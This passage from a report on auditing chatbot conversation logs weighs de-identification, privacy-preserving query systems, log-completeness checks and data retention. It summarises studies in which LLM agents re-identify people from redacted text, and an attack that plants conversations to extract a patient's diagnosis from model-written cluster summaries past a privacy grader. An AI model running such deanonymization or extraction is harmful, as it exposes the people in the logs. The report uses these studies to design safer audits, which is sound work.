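An exposed conversation doesn't always identify someone, since a first name like "Tom" on its own tells a stranger very little. The sample size also matters at least as much as the tool. Under the original assumptions, an auditor who takes 10,000 random conversations instead of 20 million would have about five exposed ones. If she asks only for conversations about suicide or medicines, far more than 5% of them may contain identifying details, but even if all 10,000 did, about 100 would be exposed.

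### What the tools wrongly remove

Setting a tool to catch more identifiers usually makes it delete more ordinary text. Nearly half of what DeidSharp removed from the nursing notes in its most thorough setting wasn't identifying.

Aghakasiri and colleagues studied the effects of such mistakes. For each tool, a computer scientist and a physician judged whether the loss of 500 pieces of wrongly removed text changed anything medically relevant. The number of relevant losses ranged from 14 for one tool on referral letters to 444 for another on hospital discharge summaries. Physicians rated most of the relevant losses as serious. The three tools whose results the team compared by text length did worse on longer texts, so they may also do worse on chat histories that run for months.

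Removing identities would hardly affect some audits. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method for working out which of several cooperating AI agents wrote which part of a text. Replacing names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders made almost no difference to the method's performance, apart from a small drop in two of the setups with six agents. Heavily redacted logs are probably enough for an auditor to find out which agent deleted a file or how soon a reviewer opened a flag. They are not enough for judging advice about sleeping pills, because a redaction tool that mistakes arithmetic for phone numbers may also remove the dose.

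### Identity without identifiers

Even a perfect tool would leave the fire station in Maria's message. Someone in Concord might know of only one firefighter in his thirties who lost his job in March. Until recently, a stranger would have needed hours of searching to identify him, and that effort protected most people. Language models with web search have made such searches much easier.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and personal links but kept facts such as employers and interests, and gave the summary to the agent, which could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

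In a larger experiment, the team matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model extracted revealing facts from each account, and a search over those facts produced the 100 most similar candidates. Other models then picked the most likely candidate and scored their confidence. When the researchers set the confidence cutoff so that 99% of accepted guesses were right, they found 45.1% of the matches. An older method, adapted from an attack on Netflix movie ratings, found 0.1%.

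These attacks rely mainly on what people say. Writing style can also identify people, and Lermen and colleagues suggest combining it with content. Having more text helps too. Lermen and colleagues tried to match the two halves of Reddit users' movie discussions. With 90% of their guesses correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one movie in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

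People have also been identified from interviews about their work. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted about people's use of AI, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to pick out 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for the publications. It returned high-confidence matches for seven interviews, and Li accepted six after checking by hand. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged nine of their matches correct and two wrong.

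Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." That answer is fair for people who knew they were speaking for publication. Maria and Tom agreed to nothing similar, so redaction would have to protect their privacy.

The closest test on ordinary chats had a less alarming result. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group and selected 30 conversations with private content. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 to an agent with web search. The agent identified one person by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of some career events. These facts came from several conversations, none of which was enough to identify the person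 by itself. The group had at most 12 users, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a large sample, but it does show that masking can fail on everyday chats.

Studying delusional spirals requires the kind of record that is easiest to trace to a user. A spiral develops over weeks, so the auditor needs one user's conversations in order. But to check single answers about medicines, she can take one conversation per user and leave the rest with the developer.

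### How much this matters for an audit

Cost gives some protection. Trying to re-identify all 20 million conversations, at $1 to $4 each, would cost $20 million to $80 million. But a sample of 10,000 would cost only $10,000 to $40,000, and a stalker who already knows his victim needs to find only one conversation. An attacker can also use a cheap model first to find the promising conversations, as Li did.

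False matches also make it harder to identify people from their conversations. In their main tests, Lermen and colleagues assumed that everyone they searched for had a match to find. In a random sample of chats, most people may have left too little information to identify them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are traceable, and an attacker correctly names half of those but also puts a wrong name to 1% of the other 9,900. He would have 50 correct names and 99 wrong ones, and he couldn't easily tell which were which.

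Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attacker who accepts only the most confident matches could find about 9% of traceable people, with 90% of guesses right, even if only one person in 10,000 were traceable. Wrong matches also hurt people, because someone falsely named as the author of a violent chat would have a hard time proving that they never wrote it.

The experiments may also overstate the danger, because people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are easier to identify than most. But stronger models have come out since, and Li points out that the interviews become easier to trace as the scientists publish more papers.

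The best reply is that an audit does not make the logs public. Sweeney, Li, and Lermen and colleagues worked with data that anyone could obtain or buy. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* accepts that publicly releasing sensitive data is risky but denies that Sweeney's findings discredit de-identification as a whole. HIPAA's expert standard already makes this distinction, because it measures the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone. A few auditors who work on a computer without internet access, under a contract that bans re-identification, can safely see much more than the public.

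Two risks remain. The conversations could leak to someone who hasn't signed the contract, and auditors could identify people without meaning to. HHS gives the example of a researcher who recognizes a relative from an unusual series of operations. AI models can do something similar, and auditors will need them to get through thousands of conversations. Ko and colleagues gave three models pairs of small invented datasets with one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person 77% of the time without being asked. A privacy instruction cut this to 7%, but the model then completed slightly fewer of its assigned tasks. An audit contract should therefore cover the auditor's software as well as her staff.

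### Judging how a chatbot treated a suicidal user

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a chatbot responds safely to suicidal users. One conversation in her sample is with Jess, a 16-year-old writing late on a Tuesday night. Her father, a high school coach in a small town, died in a car crash that the local paper covered. Jess gives her name and school. She says her mother is working at the hospital until seven, and that she will "see Dad on Friday." The chatbot wishes them a nice time. It gives her the number of a crisis line only when she mentions her mother's sleeping pills.

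| Detail | Does the auditor need it? | What she could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Name, school, mother's employer | No | Placeholders |
| Age | Yes, because minors may need stricter safeguards | 16, which Safe Harbor allows |
| Tuesday night and Friday | Yes, to judge how urgent the danger was | "Late at night" and "in three days" |
| Mother out until seven | Yes, because Jess was alone | "Her mother is out until morning" |
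| The pills | Yes | The original words |
| Father's death | Yes, but not how he died or what he did | "Her father died recently" |
| Crisis line number | Yes, to check that it is right | The original number |

The father's death is the most important detail and the easiest to trace, because a newspaper story about the crash would identify the family. But if a strict redaction tool deleted it, "see Dad on Friday" would look like plans for a visit. The auditor would pass the chatbot's reply as harmless, although it was the worst failure in the conversation. Replacing the crash with "her father died recently" solves this, but someone has to understand the conversation to know that the death must stay in. If the developer's staff write the replacement, they are editing evidence of their own product's failure.

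A tool that masks phone numbers also hides whether the chatbot gave a real crisis line. A tool that replaces them with invented numbers is worse, because it makes a correct number look like one the chatbot made up. DeidSharp leaves numbers of three digits or fewer unchanged, so it would keep 988, the US crisis line, but it might not keep longer helpline numbers. A developer could avoid this by giving its tool a list of public helplines to keep and by treating the chatbot's answers differently from the user's messages.

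A teacher at Jess's school might recognize even the edited version. The auditor should start with the redacted text and see the original only when she can't reach a judgment without it. HIPAA lets a hospital attach a code to each de-identified record and use it later to find the patient, as long as the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the method secret. A developer could do the same with conversations, and only the developer, which has the originals anyway, could trace a code back to a user. The auditor could then cite the code to ask for the original of one sentence, or to tell the developer that the user may still be in danger.

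## Examining logs without taking a copy, and checking that none are missing

An auditor who holds a copy of the logs relies on redaction to protect the people in them. If the logs stay with the developer, she needs much less redaction. Under query access, the auditor sends queries, the developer's computers run them on the logs, and she receives only the results. She might ask how often the chatbot discussed sleeping pills and alcohol without a warning, and get back a single number.

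Developers already study their own users in a similar way, so there is some evidence on how well it works. But an auditor who can't see the logs will have trouble noticing that some are missing.

### Summaries written by a model

Anthropic introduced its system in *Clio* (2024) and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, set out its main steps:

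1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. The system converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups similar answers into clusters.
3. It drops clusters with too few conversations or users.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
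5. Another model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system drops any that score 1 or 2.

The output is a set of descriptions, each with the number of conversations it covers. Anthropic has used these descriptions to find false alarms in its own safeguards, by clustering conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged and looking for clusters with little worrying content. Many were about résumés or the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. An auditor could instead look for clusters of worrying conversations that the classifiers rarely flag.

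In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR write questions for it to run on Claude users' conversations. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff checked the final questions before the company ran them, and employees reviewed every cluster description before releasing it. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo.

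The contracts let Anthropic object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy, and the groups may publish findings that embarrass the company. But Anthropic edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.33% of the clusters it reviewed in each study. When a cluster revealed misuse, the company held back only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. That rule is sensible for this data, which anyone can download, but an auditor of safeguards needs to know how users got around them.

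Anthropic also warns against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them unless it can answer "nothing notable." Claude is also encouraged to name harms plainly in its descriptions, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice." Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations.

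The minimum cluster size is a bigger obstacle to finding rare harms. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example. With that minimum and a sample of 250,000 conversations, a harm has to occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to form its own cluster. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in the sample, and the system would drop those cases or merge them into a larger cluster. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect privacy, which will hide more of these harms.

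### Fixed categories

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a different method. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details. Language models then classified each message using fixed lists of up to 333 categories, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers never saw the messages, but they tested the classifiers on WildChat conversations that people had labeled by hand.

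Fixed categories give steadier counts than clusters, but only for topics that someone thought of in advance. The study's 24 topics include no category for delusional spirals, so the classifier might have labeled such a conversation as personal reflection or role play.

The sample also left out deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, people who weren't logged in, users who said they were under 18, and anyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but in an audit they would remove Jess, the 16-year-old whose father had died, and the account that OpenAI banned eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shootings. An auditor therefore has to ask how the developer built the sample before looking at any percentages.

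For one part of the study, OpenAI wanted to compare how people in different occupations use ChatGPT. An outside company held the employment data in a data clean room, a system that combines two organizations' records without showing either one the other's. Six of the study's authors and the outside company had to approve each analysis, and the system released results only for groups of at least 100 users. A regulator could use a similar arrangement to link chat logs with hospital records.

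### An attack on the summaries

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get one person's secrets out of a system like Clio. They built a local copy and filled it with 1,000 WildChat conversations and an invented medical chat. The simulated attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker planted conversations in the data, read the descriptions the system produced, and tried to name the patient's disease.

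When Claude models ran the system, the attacker named the disease correctly for 39% of 100 such patients, while someone guessing from the known facts alone was right for 22%. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description clearly gave the disease away, answered for 17% of patients and was always right. With Qwen, a family of open models, the cautious attacker answered for 65% and was nearly always right.

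Across all the model families tested, the model that grades descriptions for privacy flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the cautious attacker had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top grade. Its stated reason was often that they contained no names or locations.

A larger dataset protects people better. When the system ran on Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could confidently name the disease for 26% of patients in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000, and 2% in one of 100,000.

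Anthropic had the 2026 results tested by privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who failed to identify any user in two weeks. The company considers planted conversations impractical because it samples at random from heavy traffic and doesn't publish a study's dates until the study is over. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that a privacy test should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

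Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for a single study. If the study drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, for example, a given chat would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included, whatever the attacker planted. The argument is weaker for an annual audit, because an attacker could more easily anticipate the audit and its questions about self-harm or weapons. But the attacker also has to see the descriptions, and an auditor can keep them confidential and publish only her conclusions.

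### Differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't depend on a model's judgment about what is sensitive. It adds random noise to results, so that a reader can't confidently tell whether any one record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results E,

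Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr stands for probability. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the chance of any result, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, and it is zero in the example below.

Suppose the auditor asks how many users received advice about pills and alcohol without a warning. Each user can add at most one to the count. With an epsilon (ε) of 0.5, Maria's presence in the data can make any answer at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. The system can achieve this by adding a random number to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The distribution's scale is 1/ε, here 2. The chance that the size of the error exceeds t is e^(−t/2), so 95% of errors are within 2 × ln 20, or about 6.

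A true count of 200 will nearly always come out between 194 and 206, which is accurate enough for an audit, but a true count of 3 could plausibly come out anywhere from −3 to 9. When the true count is zero, the system reports 3 or more about 11% of the time, so an auditor who sees a 3 can't tell whether the harm happened to anyone. Differential privacy is meant to hide individual cases, which are what an auditor investigating a rare harm is looking for.

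Each further question weakens the protection, because the epsilons add up. Ten questions with an epsilon of 0.5 each have a total epsilon of 5, and e^5 is about 148. Somebody therefore has to limit the number of questions, but an auditor usually needs to follow up on what she finds. If the developer sets the limit, the developer can use it to stop an audit that is becoming uncomfortable.

Protecting everything a user contributes takes more noise than protecting a single conversation. Urania, a system from Google researchers, protects single conversations rather than users. If a count covers conversations and one user may contribute up to 20, protecting that user at an epsilon of 0.5 requires noise of scale 40, and the reported count is then within about 120 of the true count 95% of the time. The difference matters for delusional spirals because they develop over many conversations.

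Urania produces summaries like Clio's, but adds noise at several points. It finds cluster centers by a noisy method, adds noise to each cluster's size, and skips clusters that seem too small. For each sampled conversation, a model chooses up to five fitting keywords from a fixed list, which has about 200 keywords in some versions. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the description from the most frequent keywords, without access to any conversation. The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for the clustering, the sizes and the keywords. The privacy guarantee holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions about names.

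When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with Claude models, the cautious attacker was right 48% of the time at an epsilon of 25 and 65% of the time at 50, instead of always. Both settings guarantee very little privacy. At 25, one record can make a result about 72 billion times as likely, so the guarantee alone would have allowed the attacker to do better.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much useful detail Urania loses. Google's study of its image tools, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), applied Urania to people's prompts and reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a non-private method. Annamalai and colleagues point to Liu and colleagues' own finding that the summaries cover fewer topics. Coverage matters more to an auditor, since a well-written summary doesn't help her if it omits the harm. The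 keyword list may cause some omissions, because a harm that few people have encountered may have no keyword.

Differentially private methods can also handle combinations of attributes poorly. *SHIP* (2026), a paper on a newer method, notes that earlier work on finding unknown categories mostly handles one attribute at a time. An auditor using those earlier methods might learn how many users are minors and how many mention self-harm, but not how many minors mention self-harm.

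### Secure enclaves

Auditors could also write their own programs and have them run on the logs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at Dailymotion, a French video site, with software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Dailymotion put its recommendation data on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data to practice on. The researchers wrote a program and explained what it would measure. Dailymotion then approved the program and let it run on the real data. The researchers found that the site's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

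Dailymotion could have refused any question. Beers and Toner therefore suggest that laws may be needed to make companies accept important research. A less honest company could also approve one program, run another, and report whatever results it liked.

A secure enclave is designed to prevent that. Its chip encrypts everything in memory so that the company operating the machine can't read it. The chip also uses secret numbers, stored in it at the factory, to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. Before sending anything to the enclave, each party checks that the signed hash matches the software it agreed to.

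OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public biology questions. Each side examined stand-ins for the other's files and approved the code. The enclave then ran the code, and only the researcher who had started the job received the results. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including just over a minute of computing. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this trial had no real secrets to protect.

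*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 AVERI, an auditing research institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Google couldn't see the prompts, and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a similar test.

This arrangement normally fails only if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, or if someone finds a flaw in the software or hardware. In the Gemini test, though, Google supplied the model, the cloud, and the service that signed and verified the enclave's report, and some of its code was closed to inspection. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but an auditor who suspected Google of cheating might not.

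Both trials tested models rather than logs. To examine logs, the developer would load conversations into the enclave and the auditor would load her classifier. The developer wouldn't need to see how the classifier works, because Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if those parts can use only approved functions that don't send data out. Hiding the classifier would stop the developer from preparing for the auditor's exact questions. The results would still need protection, since a count of one matching conversation can reveal as much as a transcript.

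### Reading rooms

Sometimes a person has to read the conversation, as with Jess's remark about seeing her father on Friday. The auditor could do this in a supervised reading room at the developer's premises, on a computer with no internet connection. She would search the logs, read the conversations she needed and take notes. Somebody would check the notes for names and secrets before she left.

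*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that outsiders who test models have only the access and data their task requires, and that their access end with the task. It lists access that outlasts the task as a risk. These security principles also suit reading rooms.

Working in a reading room is slow, and the auditor may still recognize or remember someone in the logs. Whoever checks her notes will also learn what she has found. If that person works for the developer, the company can prepare its defense or alter related records before she has finished. The notes should therefore be checked by an outsider bound by the same confidentiality rules as the auditor.

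### How many conversations an auditor needs

The sample has to be large if the harm is rare. If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations contain no case of it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be about 3/p when p is small. The reading times below assume one minute per conversation and 2,000 hours in a working year.

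| How often the harm occurs | Random conversations needed | Time for one person to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours, or two and a half years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 50,000 hours, or 25 years |

A harm that occurs once in 100,000 messages is still worth finding. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If one in 100,000 led to a dangerous answer, there would be about 26,000 dangerous answers a day.

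A single case proves that the harm exists, but an auditor needs roughly 100 cases to estimate its rate to within about 20%. If the harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, finding that many cases means searching about 10 million conversations. No audit team can read them all, so a model has to go through them first.

Developers already use automated screening in their own studies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looked for signs that Claude was disempowering its users, used automated classifiers to narrow 1,499,397 interactions to 110,233 (7.35%), and no person reviewed the raw conversations. At the same rate, a screen would reduce 300,000 conversations to about 22,000, which one auditor could read in about nine weeks.

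The screen will miss some harmful conversations, and reading a sample of the conversations it rejected will reveal few of them. If the screen misses a fifth of the harms that occur once in 100,000 conversations, about two in every million rejected conversations are harmful. An auditor who read 10,000 rejected conversations would have a 2% chance of finding one. She can learn more by running the screen on conversations already known to be harmful, such as the donated logs of delusional spirals.

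### Checking that the log is complete

All these calculations are valid only if the auditor's sample comes from the full log. But the developer stores the log, controls what goes into the sample, and has an interest in the result. An enclave can prove that the right program ran, but not that the developer loaded every conversation. Beers and Toner mention checks for deleted logs only as a possible feature of future systems. Records can also be left out by accident, as when Anthropic's first incident search missed a batch of transcripts.

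Engineers can chain a log's entries so that later changes are detectable. When the chatbot answers Maria, the system calculates a hash from her entry and the previous entry's hash. It then uses her hash to calculate the next entry's, and so on. If somebody later deletes her conversation, or changes its self-harm score from medium to low, the hashes stop matching from that point in the log onward.

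The developer could get around this by recalculating the whole chain, so it must regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the regulator. If it sends one every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of logs. The outsider learns nothing about Maria, because nobody can read a conversation from the hash of a long chain.

Users must still be able to delete their chats. The system can store the text separately and put only a hash of it in the chain, computed from the text and a random number so that nobody can test guesses about what the text said. When a user deletes a chat, the system erases the text and the random number, but the hash stays in the chain and shows that an entry existed. The auditor can then ask why the text is gone and check whether deletions are unusually common among flagged chats.

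In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic drew the samples. If the auditor draws her own, the developer first has to fix a numbered list of all conversations and give her its hash, and only then should she choose random numbers from it. If she reveals her choice earlier, the developer can still drop an awkward conversation and renumber the rest. She should also compare the length of the list with a separate total, such as the number of requests API customers paid for.

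### Comparing the log with users' copies

An auditor can use copies held by users to check for missing conversations without relying on the developer's list. Suppose the developer has lost or removed 1% of its conversations at random, and the auditor collects one conversation from each of 300 unconnected users. The chance that the log still contains all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of discovering that conversations are missing.

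Researchers have collected far more than 300. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their complete histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. A program on each volunteer's own computer removed names and contact details before the upload. For a completeness check, the program would have to calculate the hash before removing anything, because the edited text would no longer match the developer's.

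If a developer removed whole accounts, the auditor would have only one chance to notice per user, however many conversations each user had. The 1,252 users would give a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 0.24% of accounts. The volunteers all did paid work online and two-thirds were men, so a gap among American teenagers would probably go unnoticed. The exports also come from the developer, so a conversation removed before the user asks for a copy will be missing from both the export and the logs. To detect that, the auditor needs copies that users saved earlier, or a program that saves conversations as they happen.

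Deliberate removal is much harder to catch. If a developer deletes only the worst conversation in every 100,000, the 300 copies have a 0.3% chance of including one. But the auditor can seek copies from people who have been harmed, since they are far more likely to hold the conversations that a dishonest developer would want to remove. If the developer has deleted half of those conversations at random, copies from five harmed users give her a 97% chance of finding a gap. Donated logs are useless for measuring how common a harm is because they overrepresent harmed users, but that same bias helps the auditor find deletions.

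Users' copies contain no classifier scores or review notes, so they can't show whether the developer has removed any. None of these checks for missing entries helps if an entry was false from the start, since a hash chain preserves false scores as well as true ones. The chain also won't have a gap if the software never logs certain conversations.

To test for false entries, the auditor can open ordinary accounts, hold conversations that should trigger a flag, and later look for them in the log. She knows what was said and when, so she can check the text, the time, the score and what the reviewer did next. This works only if the developer can't recognize her accounts. She can also compare the log with records that business customers keep, and an employee may report that the company has been falsifying entries. Even together, these checks fall short of AAL-4, the level at which an auditor could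 rule out serious deception.

### When the developer refuses

When a client withholds records, a financial auditor following International Standard on Auditing 705 first asks management to lift the restriction. If it refuses, she takes the matter to the people who oversee management, usually the board, and looks for other evidence.

If the auditor still can't get enough evidence, and the gap could hide a significant error in one part of the accounts, she gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, she resigns or issues a disclaimer, a statement that she can't give an opinion. A refusal alone doesn't justify an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong, because she needs evidence for that.

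When logs are missing, an AI auditor could qualify her opinion or decline to give one, as financial auditors do. If a developer gave her everything except the review notes, she could confirm that its classifier works and state that she couldn't check whether staff act on the flags. If it refused her a random sample, she should decline to give an opinion on how often harm occurs. The financial standard applies even when nobody is at fault, such as when a fire has destroyed the records. An AI auditor would likewise have to qualify her opinion about customers with zero data retention, unless those customers showed her their own logs.

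The threat works on listed companies because the US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept accounts with a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of this kind. AI developers have less to lose, since no American law requires a clean audit before a model is released. They can also decline voluntary tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. That refusal concerned a model rather than logs, and the details came from people who spoke to the Financial Times.

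A legislature could make refusals more consequential by requiring every audit report to list the records the auditor requested but did not receive, and by forbidding the developer to redact that list. It could also adopt a rule like Medicare's, which denies a hospital's claim for payment when the hospital doesn't send the supporting documents. Under such a rule, a developer that advertises that its classifier catches 95% of self-harm conversations, but withholds the sample needed to check that figure, would have to stop advertising the figure.

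## How long logs are kept and how they are destroyed

An auditor can examine only logs that have been kept, but Maria and Tom are safest if theirs are deleted, because a deleted conversation can't leak or turn up in a lawsuit. Medicine faced the same conflict long before chatbots existed and mostly chose to keep the records.

### How long hospitals keep records

HIPAA sets no retention period (how long a custodian must or may keep a record before destroying it). The Privacy Rule protects a dead patient's information for 50 years, but HHS's *Since the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects a decedent’s health information* explains that a hospital may destroy the record as soon as state or other law permits. Most state laws require records to be kept for six or seven years, and some set no period, according to *HIPAA Records Retention*.

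HIPAA regulates how hospitals destroy records. Hospitals must protect a record for as long as they have it, "including through disposal," according to *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule require covered entities*, a page by the compliance company Accountable. In practice, they shred or burn paper and wipe or destroy drives so that nobody can recover the contents.

HHS's *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI* confirms that a hospital's contractor (its "business associate"), by contrast, generally needn't keep records after its work for the hospital ends. Its contract must instead require it to return or destroy them at that point if feasible. If neither is feasible, the contractor must keep protecting the records and use them only for the purposes that make returning or destroying them infeasible.

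A patient can copy her medical record and ask for corrections, but she can't order its deletion, even in New Hampshire, where the state treats the medical information in it as her property. Her next doctor may need to know about an allergy, and a court may need the chart to decide a malpractice claim. Chat logs are rarely useful in this way, since her next doctor won't look for her history in them. New Hampshire's consumer privacy act lets her tell a chatbot's developer to delete her data, including her chats, with some exceptions, but the act doesn't apply to medical records that HIPAA protects.

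### How long AI developers keep logs

The table compares the main terms. The OpenAI column comes mostly from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and the Google column comes from Google's help pages and API terms as they stood in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes the setting, or up to 72 hours with history off |
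| Workplace chats | The employer sets the period on Enterprise plans | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | The employer sets the period |
| API text | 30 days | 30 days | 55 days on the Gemini API, to detect abuse |
| Zero data retention | No text | No text, except for legal or misuse reasons, but classifier results remain | Possible on Google Cloud if the customer turns off certain features |
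| Flagged, reviewed or training data | Longer if law or security requires | Flagged text up to 2 years, its scores up to 7, training data up to 5 | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |

With a 30-day limit, an auditor who arrives in December can read about a twelfth of the year's API conversations. Anthropic may delete the text of a flagged chat after two years but keeps the score for another five, so an auditor could count the old flags but not check whether they were right.

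Anthropic's five-year period applies only to users who let it train models on their chats, and the company removes identifying details first. It also keeps rated or reported chats for five years, under both its consumer terms and *How long do you store my organization's data?* Both collections last long enough for an audit, but neither is a random sample. People who rate an answer have often noticed something unusual about it, and people who allow training may be less worried about privacy than others.

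### Europe's minimum and maximum

The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other EU law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. This requirement has been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028.

The Act's six-month minimum is short for investigating an incident. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, about seven months later. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account eight months before the killings. Neither case involved a high-risk system under the Act, but a developer that kept similar logs for only six months would have deleted them before anyone knew they were needed as evidence.

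Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose for using the data requires. The article sets no fixed period, so the company has to justify the one it chooses. Article 17 lets people demand erasure when, for example, the company no longer needs the data or they withdraw the consent it relied on. A company may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data, if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if erasure would seriously impair research or statistics in the public interest.

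The supplier of a medical symptom checker could therefore cite the AI Act to refuse a user's demand for erasure within the six months. The developer of an ordinary chatbot couldn't, and a voluntary contract with an auditor wouldn't create a legal obligation to keep the logs. A law that requires audits would need to set its own retention period, or users could lawfully have much of the evidence erased before the auditor arrived.

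### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted. The news organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement had requested the order in January. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order "wholesale preservation," but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the deleted chats. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would keep them without an order.

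On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers except those with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. So ordinary users lost the privacy they had been promised, while large organizations with negotiated terms kept theirs.

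At a hearing on May 27, Wang said that the data wouldn't become public and that the order was "not forever," according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, arguing in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified it.

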